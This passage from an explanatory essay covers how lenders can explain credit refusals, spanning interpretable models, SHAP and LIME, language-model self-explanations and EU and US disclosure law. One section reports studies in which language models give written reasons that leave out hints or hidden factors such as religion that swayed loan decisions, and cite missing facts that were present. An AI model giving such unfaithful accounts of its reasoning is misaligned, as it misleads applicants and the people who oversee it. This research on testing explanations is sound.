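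Additive models may even do better than complex ones when the data change. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built a spline-based GA²M that ranked in the top third of more than 30 models across 300 datasets. For 40 datasets with numerical outcomes, they then removed whole regions of cases from the training data and tested the model on those regions, as if a lender met a type of applicant it had never seen. The model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method (p = 0.006). A smooth curve probably extends into a gap in the data more sensibly than a tree does. However, the researchers were testing their own model against one rival, and they used an algorithm to search for especially difficult gaps.

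Also, no single type of readable model is always the best substitute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting numbers. For yes/no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would be, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for very small models also took much longer to train.

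### When a readable model stops being readable

Dimitriadis and colleagues' model has a term for every pair of features, and they report that leaving out the pairs made it less accurate. A model like this with the seventeen coded inputs of Pratama and Tseng's credit model would have 17 curves, one for each input, and 136 maps, one for each pair. All the numbers would be available, but nobody would check them all to understand one refusal. Rudin suggests that people can hold seven items in mind, give or take two.

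Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise maps from EBMs and a similar method are often too jagged for an expert to compare with what she knows about the subject. He restricts every map to one simple shape, an asymmetric hill. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and came close to GA²Ms. Making a model easier to read therefore still seems to reduce its accuracy slightly, even among models that all count as interpretable.

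Correlated features make the curves ambiguous. Suppose again that everyone with a regular income has a salary account and nobody else does. One additive model could give 200 points for the income and none for the account, another 100 for each, and a third all 200 for the account. All three give every real applicant the same score, so the data can't be used to determine which is right. An explanation based on the third model would attribute a refused applicant's lost points to her missing salary account. This would describe the model accurately but be a poor guide to why people repay their loans. When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, one version fits the data only slightly better than the others, so a few new records can move points from one curve to another.

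Pairwise terms also bring back the question of how to divide the toy lender's 200 extra points. We can rewrite its formula as

Score = 250 + 300A + 200B + 100C + 200(A − ½)(B − ½)

This version gives every applicant the same score as the original, but its income plot shows a gain of 300 points instead of 200, and the pairwise term then adds or subtracts 50. The software has to use one way of writing the model, and the impression people get from the income plot alone depends on which one it uses. We can avoid this problem for a single applicant by showing her the scores she would get with and without an income, as in a counterfactual explanation.

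A model can be easy to read and still be unfair. The rule lists for rearrest did not use race, and even when Angelino and colleagues made race available, no optimal list included it. But the lists wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black people than for white people, much as COMPAS did. Black people in the data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6), and the lists depend on age and prior offences. Because the rules are public, people can argue about whether a court should use prior offences in this way. But to discover the unequal error rates, they also need records of the people the rules were applied to.

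Readability also depends on the reader. A study summarised by TU Dortmund found that a model's readable form does not guarantee that end users will find it explainable. This fits the apartment experiments, in which people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake.

### Choosing between them

A readable model is the natural choice when each feature means something by itself, the outcomes are noisy, and several very different algorithms perform about equally well. Credit and rearrest data often meet these conditions. The case is stronger if the people affected need to check their data or contest the result. A readable model may also lead to better predictions over time, because developers who can read it notice faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%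 on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), more complex models can be more accurate when the pattern is complex and there are enough data, spread over the whole range of each feature, to learn it. Images are the clearest example of where a black box has more to offer, since people can't interpret a short list of pixels. Even for images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and that are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. The argument for a black box is also stronger if people can check its answers independently before acting on them, as when a scan leads to a biopsy. A lender, by contrast, can't check whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

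Lenders have other reasons to prefer black boxes. A readable model takes skilled work to build, and a company that sells scores may lose its income if anyone can copy the formula. Applicants could also learn to game the formula. Rudin replies that people can game only a badly designed score, because raising a well-designed one should mean becoming a better borrower. That seems too optimistic, since deposits from a friend can imitate a regular income even if income is sensible to measure.

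Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, because regulators wouldn't have to decide what counts as equal performance. It would also give lenders a reason to try to build a good interpretable model, which many never do.

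For a fair comparison, a lender should tune both kinds of model with equal care, test them on people who applied after the training period, and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. If the difference is smaller than the variation from one test to the next, as it was for the rule lists and COMPAS, the lender would lose no measurable accuracy by switching to the readable model. If the black box is clearly better, some creditworthy people will get loans that the readable model would have refused them. The lender then has to weigh that benefit against the harder-to-verify explanations it would give everyone it refuses.

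## How far can the decisions of large neural networks be explained?

A lender could also give a whole application, including letters and bank statements, to a large language model and ask it whether to approve the loan. A language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on a vast number of examples. Rudin's case for readable models rests mostly on data in tables, where each column already has a meaning, unlike the text of a letter. No known point score or short rule list can interpret a letter as well as a large network can. The methods for explaining a network's decisions also work less well in this setting.

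### Why words and pixels make poor features

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose an applicant writes, "I have not missed a payment since 2019." Deleting "not" reverses the meaning, so a deletion test would probably rank "not" as very important. But telling her that "not" counted in her favour doesn't explain the decision, because the whole sentence counted. Its meaning depends on several words at once, much as the toy lender's 200 extra points depend on both income and debt. The problem is worse for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

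Deletion also creates unnatural inputs, as it did with the greyed-out photographs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model doesn't learn during ordinary training to treat the usual stand-ins for a missing word, such as a row of zeros or a padding symbol, as an absence of information.

A small comparison shows how much accuracy a readable model can lose on text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested two models that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A simple word-counting model was right 63% of the time. A classifier that used the internal numbers of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by today's standards, was right 76% of the time. A better word-counting model might narrow the gap, but film reviews are also an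 easy case for word counting, because a single word such as "awful" is often enough to classify a sentence.

### Scoring what is inside the network

We can score units inside the network instead of words. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a much longer list. Only a few entries in the list are active at a time, and ideally each one stands for something a person can name. Researchers call these entries features too, though they describe the model's internal state rather than inputs such as income.

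Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP gives these internal features the right scores. They trained two small classifiers, a weighted sum and a neural network, to use the internal features to predict whether a sentence was positive, and ran SHAP on both. Then they changed one internal feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

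The scores could be right in two separate ways. They get *importance* right if features with larger scores cause larger shifts, and *direction* right if the sign of the score matches the sign of the shift. For 116 internal features, the correlations were:

| Scores compared with the measured shifts | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the weighted sum | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP on the small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
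| The weights of the weighted sum | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant. SHAP therefore gave some information about which features mattered and none about which way they pushed.

The SHAP scores may fail on direction largely because they are averages over 2,000 sentences. In a weighted sum, as in the linear credit model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Over many sentences of the same kind, those differences nearly cancel, so the sign of what remains is mostly chance. The weights don't have this problem, and they did track direction. SHAP scores for single sentences also did better than the averages. Among the features active in a sentence, they had correlations with direction of 0.14 for the weighted sum and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. A refused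 applicant needs the scores for her own case, but a correlation of 0.14 would still leave her mostly guessing which way each feature pushed the decision.

On the small neural network, the results of SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations with one another of between 0.42 and 0.80, and agreed much less with the measured shifts. So a lender that found all three methods in agreement would have learned little about the language model.

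Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked an affected internal feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it did so only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose word preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that the effect of a deletion spreads over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. This is discouraging for explaining loan decisions, because lenders often refuse people for something that is missing.

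In these tests, SHAP explained the two classifiers, while the shifts came from GPT-2. A classifier can pick up information that the language model contains but never uses, so SHAP could describe the classifier perfectly and still fail the tests. The results also come from one layer of one small model on one task. The internal features are uncertain too. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts found different features.

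### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also write an explanation of its own decision, and many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This takes little effort, and the result already reads like a letter explaining a refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt such explanations. The model has no access to the processes that generate its output, so its account is unlikely to come from introspection. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. The account may be coherent but misleading because the model made something up or went along with what the user seemed to want.

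Researchers have used hints to test whether a model's written reasoning faithfully explains its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can leave out an influence that steered the answer (recounted in Rastogi, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For some kinds of hint, the reasoning was faithful only 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

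Training a model to reason at length does seem to make its explanations more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison where three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the only hints tested were suggestions from the user. It also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows, but an applicant would probably see only the answer. Even the internal reasoning can fail to show how a model reached its answer, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes models that settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning.

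A hint test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for other influences in several tasks, including loan approval. They had a language model suggest factors that might affect a decision, then write two versions of each application that differed in one factor. Seven models from 2025 decided on both versions and gave their reasoning. A factor counted as hidden if it shifted a model's decisions significantly in one direction but the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision had flipped. Saying that the factor played no part also counted as citing it.

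In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, treating the applicant's debt relative to income as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, finding that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither response mentioned religion. A single flipped decision could be chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on another run. But across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

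Most applicants would have got the same decision with either sentence. The net difference is about 90 applications in 2,500. Neither an applicant reading her own letter nor a loan officer reading the letters one by one could detect this difference, because debt is a good reason to refuse a loan.

Models do often mention what they use. Among the combinations of model and factor where Arcuschin and colleagues found no hidden effect, 83% were ruled out because the model cited the factor too often. For a third of the hidden effects, the 95% confidence interval included zero, so some of them may not be real. The loan applications were synthetic, and language models both wrote the variations and judged whether a reason had been cited.

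Rastogi tested stated reasons more directly. If a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, we can supply the fact and ask again. One model had to say which film's director died later, and it ruled out one film, saying that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length didn't change its choice.

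Such clear cases were rare. In about 380 comparisons with three small open models, the missing fact alone switched the choice to the rejected option in 25, and the irrelevant sentence alone did so in 7. In the rest, the two sentences had the same effect. With a second group of models, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sentences also differed consistently in fluency, and the main effect weakened when Rastogi compared only the pairs closest in fluency. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

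That caution about causes does not apply to one finding. When the models claimed that a specific fact was missing, the profile contained it about 32% of the time. Similarly, a lender's letter might refuse an applicant for lack of proof of income when she had attached the proof. The applicant could catch that error, and so could the lender before sending the letter.

Even a careful study may not settle how faithful these explanations are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each test measures faithfulness indirectly and relies on its own assumptions, and that the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

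### A language model built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first is *agreement*, which means the scores must predict the effect of changing what they describe. If a concept has a score of 2, removing it should lower the output by 2, within a stated tolerance. The second is *validity*, which means the changed state must be one that occurred in the model's training. SHAP fails this condition when it replaces missing words with a stand-in that did not occur in training.

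To meet the validity condition, the researchers trained the model to fill in words hidden behind a mask symbol. The model learned from many such texts to treat the symbol as missing information. When they later trained it to follow instructions, they kept hiding words in users' requests so that requests with parts removed would still resemble its training data.

For agreement, they added a layer just before the output that splits the network's internal numbers into three parts:

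internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The output scores for possible next words are a weighted sum of this state, so we can calculate each part's contribution exactly. Suppose the word "refuse" gets a score of 5, of which 2 comes from a concept named "missing income", 2.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. If we remove the income concept at this layer and leave the rest unchanged, the score falls to 3.

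The sum is exact by definition, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out, and it would be exact even if the concepts contributed nothing. Training therefore has to make the model use the concepts. An automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 named concepts, and training penalised the model when it failed to detect them. Further penalties applied when unnamed concepts duplicated named ones, and the remainder was randomly removed during training so that the model would rely on it less.

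After instruction training, concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber named ones by about three to one, so it doesn't mean a person could understand 89% of a decision. Up to 160 concepts can contribute to a single token. A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The contributions would still be calculated correctly, but the explanation would leave out gender, which a refused applicant has good reason to ask about.

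The exact sum covers only the last step. It can show that "missing income" raised the score for "refuse", but not why the network activated that concept for this application. To trace an output back to the input words, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, starting from the mask symbol. The model saw this symbol in training, but the path from it to the real word runs through blends of the two, which don't occur in the training they describe. The scores also don't necessarily predict what would happen if one word were removed, so it isn't clear that they meet either condition.

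The performance cost is hard to isolate. These are average scores on standard tests, before and after instruction training:

| Model | Before (7 tests) | After (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive because its score before instruction training is within about 10% of the other models' average, and those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, which produces the version people would talk to, its score is about a quarter below the average. Some of the gap must come from using less computation in training, but these comparisons can't show how much.

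They also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and report that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation, rather than a growing penalty. This is better evidence, although it doesn't include an eight-billion-parameter model without the layer. In another trial, they made the model more strictly interpretable by removing the remainder, so that everything had to pass through concepts. This reduced capability enough that they decided to keep the remainder.

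Guide Labs designed the model, defined the conditions and chose the measures, so an independent test would be valuable. Testers could give the model loan applications with a planted reason for refusal and check whether the named concepts reveal it.

### What a refused applicant could be told

If a language model refuses a loan today, the lender shouldn't present the model's own explanation, or a list of highlighted words, as the reason. The lender can, however, test the claims in that explanation. If the model wrote that the applicant has no regular income, the lender should first check that her file doesn't show one. It can then add a regular income to the file and run the model again, several times and in several wordings, because the result may vary. It should also try adding an irrelevant sentence, since Rastogi found that such sentences can change a model's choice too.

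After such a test, the lender could write: "We found no regular income in your file. With a monthly salary added, the system approved your application in 19 of 20 runs. With an unrelated sentence added, it approved none." The applicant can check the first statement against her own records, and the lender can keep the runs as evidence for the other two. Because this is a counterfactual explanation, it doesn't rule out other reasons for the decision, including hidden ones.

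To look for hidden factors such as religion, the lender would have to compare many pairs of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. It could then tell applicants how often a change of religion altered decisions, but not whether religion had affected their own.

A lender that wants to give more reliable reasons could use the language model only to extract facts from the documents, such as monthly income and existing debts, and base the decision on a readable score. The applicant could then see the facts and the points she got for each. The language model might still misread a bank statement, but she could spot the mistake in the list of facts. The lender would lose whatever else the model could have learned from her letter, and would have to test whether that made its decisions worse.

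## What explanation does European law require?

A refused applicant in the European Union has had some legal right to an answer since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Lawyers disagreed for years about what the answer must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled part of the dispute in two judgments on credit scores, and newer laws on AI, consumer credit and platform work add similar rights. None of these laws names a method such as LIME or SHAP, so lenders have to work out whether the output of such a method counts as an explanation.

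### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person express her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception to cover decisions that a human could have made instead.

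Articles 13 and 14 require a company that obtains personal data to tell people if it makes such decisions about them, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and expected consequences. Article 15(1)(h) repeats this wording for people who ask a company what data it has on them, which they can do before or after a decision.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the GDPR but create no duties by themselves. According to *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that the GDPR creates a right to explanation, while a stricter reading gives people only a "right to be informed" about how the system works. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial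 Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues held that there was no general right to an explanation, although they accepted that significant automated decisions might require one.

If people are entitled only to general information, a lender could publish one description of its model for all applicants. Such a global explanation can be true and still mislead an applicant about why she was refused.

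Some lawyers defended the general reading by arguing that Articles 13 to 15 use the same words, so information written before any decision should be enough. According to *Right to explanation*, a commentary on the GDPR and the AI Act, the CJEU had already called Article 15 a genuine right of access, which requires more specific information than the other two. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports, however, that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights that factors carry across all cases. An Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, thought that people should get both these weights and the reasons for their own result.

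### When a credit score is itself a decision

Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau instead of calculating their own. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused an applicant in Germany a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

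If that were right, she might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* that the bureau would not owe her one because it had not made a decision, and that the lender could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates its scores.

The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The bureau must then meet the conditions in Article 22 and provide the information in Article 15(1)(h).

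How strongly a lender must rely on a credit score for Article 22 to apply is open to argument. A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 600 clearly relies on the score. The answer is less clear when a loan officer reads the score along with bank statements and overrules it in a third of cases. A lender could also add a human reviewer mainly to avoid Article 22, so a court would need to know how often that person changes the outcome.

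### The ten-euro phone contract

In the case behind the second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of poor credit. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The score that the company later disclosed to CK, however, suggested very good credit standing. The company also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

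An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information, but another court then had to decide what the company should hand over. That court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value

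The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth. If the applicants varied enough, someone could use such a list to work out the toy lender's formula, which shows why companies resist this kind of disclosure.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of the result in their case. It reasoned that people have a right to contest a decision, and that they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, even if the system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data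 the company used.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list as a general standard. They ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but left that assessment to the Austrian court. A counterfactual explanation provides this kind of information.

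The account CK received also did not match what had happened to her. The CJEU held that if Dun & Bradstreet had produced one profile for the operator and told CK about another, she was entitled to see the first and to receive an explanation of how the company reached it and why the two differed.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret, and an Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose to the applicant. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's personal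 data.

This takes the decision away from the party that benefits from secrecy and lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the model. But the applicant must first complain, and the authority needs staff who can examine a model. *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* criticises the balancing procedure as burdensome and the exclusion of in-depth technical information as a setback for people who want to assess a system independently. The second criticism seems slightly too strong, because the court ruled that a formula alone is not an adequate explanation but did not rule out making a company disclose one.

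### Newer rights to an explanation

Three newer laws apply to decisions that the GDPR may miss because a human took part in them.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
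| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, but possibly delayed |
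| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision about a platform worker that an automated system took or supported | An explanation in plain language, and written reasons for serious measures such as closing an account | Member states must adopt rules by 2 December 2026 |

The Consumer Credit Directive probably makes the most difference to loan applicants. A bank may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a loan officer make a real decision, but it will still owe the applicant an explanation under Article 18(8) of the directive if automated processing played some part in the assessment. The applicant will also be able to express her view and ask for a review.

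Górski notes that the directive doesn't define "logic" or "significance". These words come from the GDPR, so he treats the GDPR as an important guide to their meaning. The judgment about CK's phone contract is therefore likely to matter here too. The directive also requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. An explanation that lists the data used would let an applicant check whether her lender met this requirement.

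The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The AI Act was due to apply generally from August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for the relevant high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, separate from those duties, so one could read the delay as not covering it. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so a company could argue that it has no effect until the rules for those systems begin.

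Article 86 may not apply to loan applicants, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects Article 86 to add little in general now that the CJEU reads Article 22 so widely. But *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws, finds that it offers complementary protection. For example, Article 86 could help someone an employer rejected after reading an AI system's ranking, because a human made that decision.

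### Would LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual be enough?

An explanation must describe what the company "actually applied", and the person affected must be able to understand it. The first requirement is close to faithfulness, so an explanation that merely sounds right does not meet it. The second rules out most of what a developer would use to check a model.

Listing the data used is the easy part, because the lender knows what it fed into its model without needing an attribution method. It should give the full list, since a notice listing only the four features with the highest SHAP values would omit other data the model used. As the first-time borrower's case showed, an omitted feature may even be the one that determined the score.

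Explaining how the model used the data is harder. LIME's weights come from a separate linear model, which the lender never applied to anyone, and they change with the width of the neighbourhood used to fit it. A lender could perhaps use LIME as an illustration if it showed that the linear model closely follows the real one near the applicant's case, but the weights alone are hard to describe as the principles the lender applied.

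SHAP has a better claim to meeting the legal requirement because it calculates its values from the lender's own model. But the −175 points for the toy applicant's missing income only compare her with the average applicant, so they don't show how many points an income would have added. A list of SHAP values without a stated baseline would leave her about as puzzled as CK was by "equal weighting".

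The counterfactual has the clearest support in the judgment, but the CJEU said only that a national court could find this kind of information sufficient, and it was discussing profiling like that in CK's case. A single counterfactual also leaves out most of the data used, so our applicant wouldn't know to check the entries for her debt and credit history.

A fuller notice could combine the two kinds of information:

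> We used three facts from your file: you have no regular income, your debt is low, and your credit history is short. You scored 400 points and needed 600. With a regular income and no other changes, you would have scored 800. With a long credit history and no other changes, you would have scored 500.

This would probably meet the CJEU's requirements, although no judgment guarantees it. The lender could also include the points for each feature, since a five-term sum is hardly the complex formula the judges had in mind. A lender with a black box could still list the data and report what happened when it changed them, but it would find it harder to describe the principles behind the result. It should also report the changes that made no difference, so that the applicant doesn't spend years making one of them.

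Legal researchers had doubts about the standard methods even before the second judgment. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each area requires an explanation to have different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them, especially correctness. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed explanations of a credit decision to legal experts, who found them hard to understand and lacking in information. This was a small study of lawyers' opinions, so it can't show how a court would rule, but applicants without legal training are unlikely to find the same explanations easier to understand.

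### When the lender chooses the explanation

A more basic problem, according to Bordt and colleagues, is that most people who ask for an explanation want to challenge the decision, while the company that provides it wants the decision to stand. They call such situations adversarial. The company chooses the method, baseline and settings, and many combinations give different but defensible explanations. They conclude that post-hoc explanation algorithms are unsuitable for achieving the law's aims, and that other mechanisms would often serve those aims better.

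The toy lender could do this without lying. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features, our applicant's missing income has a SHAP value of zero and her low debt has a value of +100. A lender that did not want to discuss her income could send her these numbers, which are correct for that baseline, and she would not learn why it refused her.

A lender also has choices when it gives a counterfactual, but a data protection authority can test the counterfactual by running the model on the changed application. The GDPR gives authorities the power to obtain all the information they need from a company, so they don't have to wait for it to claim a trade secret. CK noticed that something was wrong because her good score didn't fit her refusal. An applicant given a more carefully chosen explanation would have no such reason for suspicion, so these checks matter most where nobody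 has complained.

### Understanding a refusal and overturning it

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual methods do this badly. Unlike someone who wants recourse, a person who contests a decision thinks the lender was wrong and needs evidence of the error.

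Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and learns that she would have got the loan with €30,100. She reasonably objects that the lender should treat such similar people alike. If she is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval at €30,100. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that nearly always lead to the same decision. Even when an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. That is true of most models, so the lender has no strong reason to change its mind about her.

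They propose three kinds of evidence that would give it one:

- *Incorrect data.* The file shows no regular income because a clerk forgot to enter it, and with the income the model would approve her.
- *Evidence the model never saw.* She has no regular income but has savings large enough to repay the whole loan.
- *Disagreement between equally good models.* The lender could have trained other models in the same way, and many of them would have approved her.

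They prove a lower bound for the last of these. If 40 of 100 such models would approve her and 60 would refuse her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. This doesn't mean her refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, because the 40 mistaken models may be the ones that would approve her, in which case the lender's model is right. But the split does show that the outcome depended partly on which model the lender happened to choose, which seems a good reason for a human to review her case.

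Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The right to express a point of view would let the applicant submit information about her savings, and the right to an explanation could include a chance to run the model on changed data. They add that standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply.

The case for disclosing incorrect data is the strongest, because the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 separately guarantees people access to their data so that they can check it. The case for disclosing disagreement between models is weaker, because the judgment requires an account of what the company applied, and the company didn't apply the other 99 models. Freiesleben and colleagues also go further than the judgment when they dismiss standard explanations. Under the judgment, telling a person how different data would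 have changed the result may be enough, and she can have enough information to contest a decision without proof that she will win.

Górski reaches a similar conclusion from the legal side. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because companies comply on paper while consumers learn nothing they can use. He wants lenders to give a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the result. He compares a bank that uses a score to a judge who hears an expert witness. Nobody expects the judge to provide a record of their brain activity, but the judge can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided it.

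A justification of this kind would give an applicant reasons to contest. But a bank could write a convincing one for a score it doesn't understand, so although a justification can support a decision, it can't replace an account of what the system did. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts.

The two fit together most easily when a person reviews the refusal. The lender can show what its system did by reporting the data and how changing them affects the result, and the reviewer can then give the lender's own reasons for upholding the refusal. A reviewer who can only repeat the score has no such reasons. Górski recalls that officials in Dutch childcare benefit cases relied on opaque risk tools because the "computer said so", and that these tools contributed to discrimination against families.

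## What must be explained in the United States and elsewhere?

A lender in the United States must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, has required this since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, the lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send its decision. If the lender refuses, it sends an adverse action notice that either lists the reasons or tells the applicant that she has a right to a statement of the reasons (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

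The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, as quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, it isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The toy lender therefore can't just write, "You scored 400 and needed 600."

### What the notice has to say

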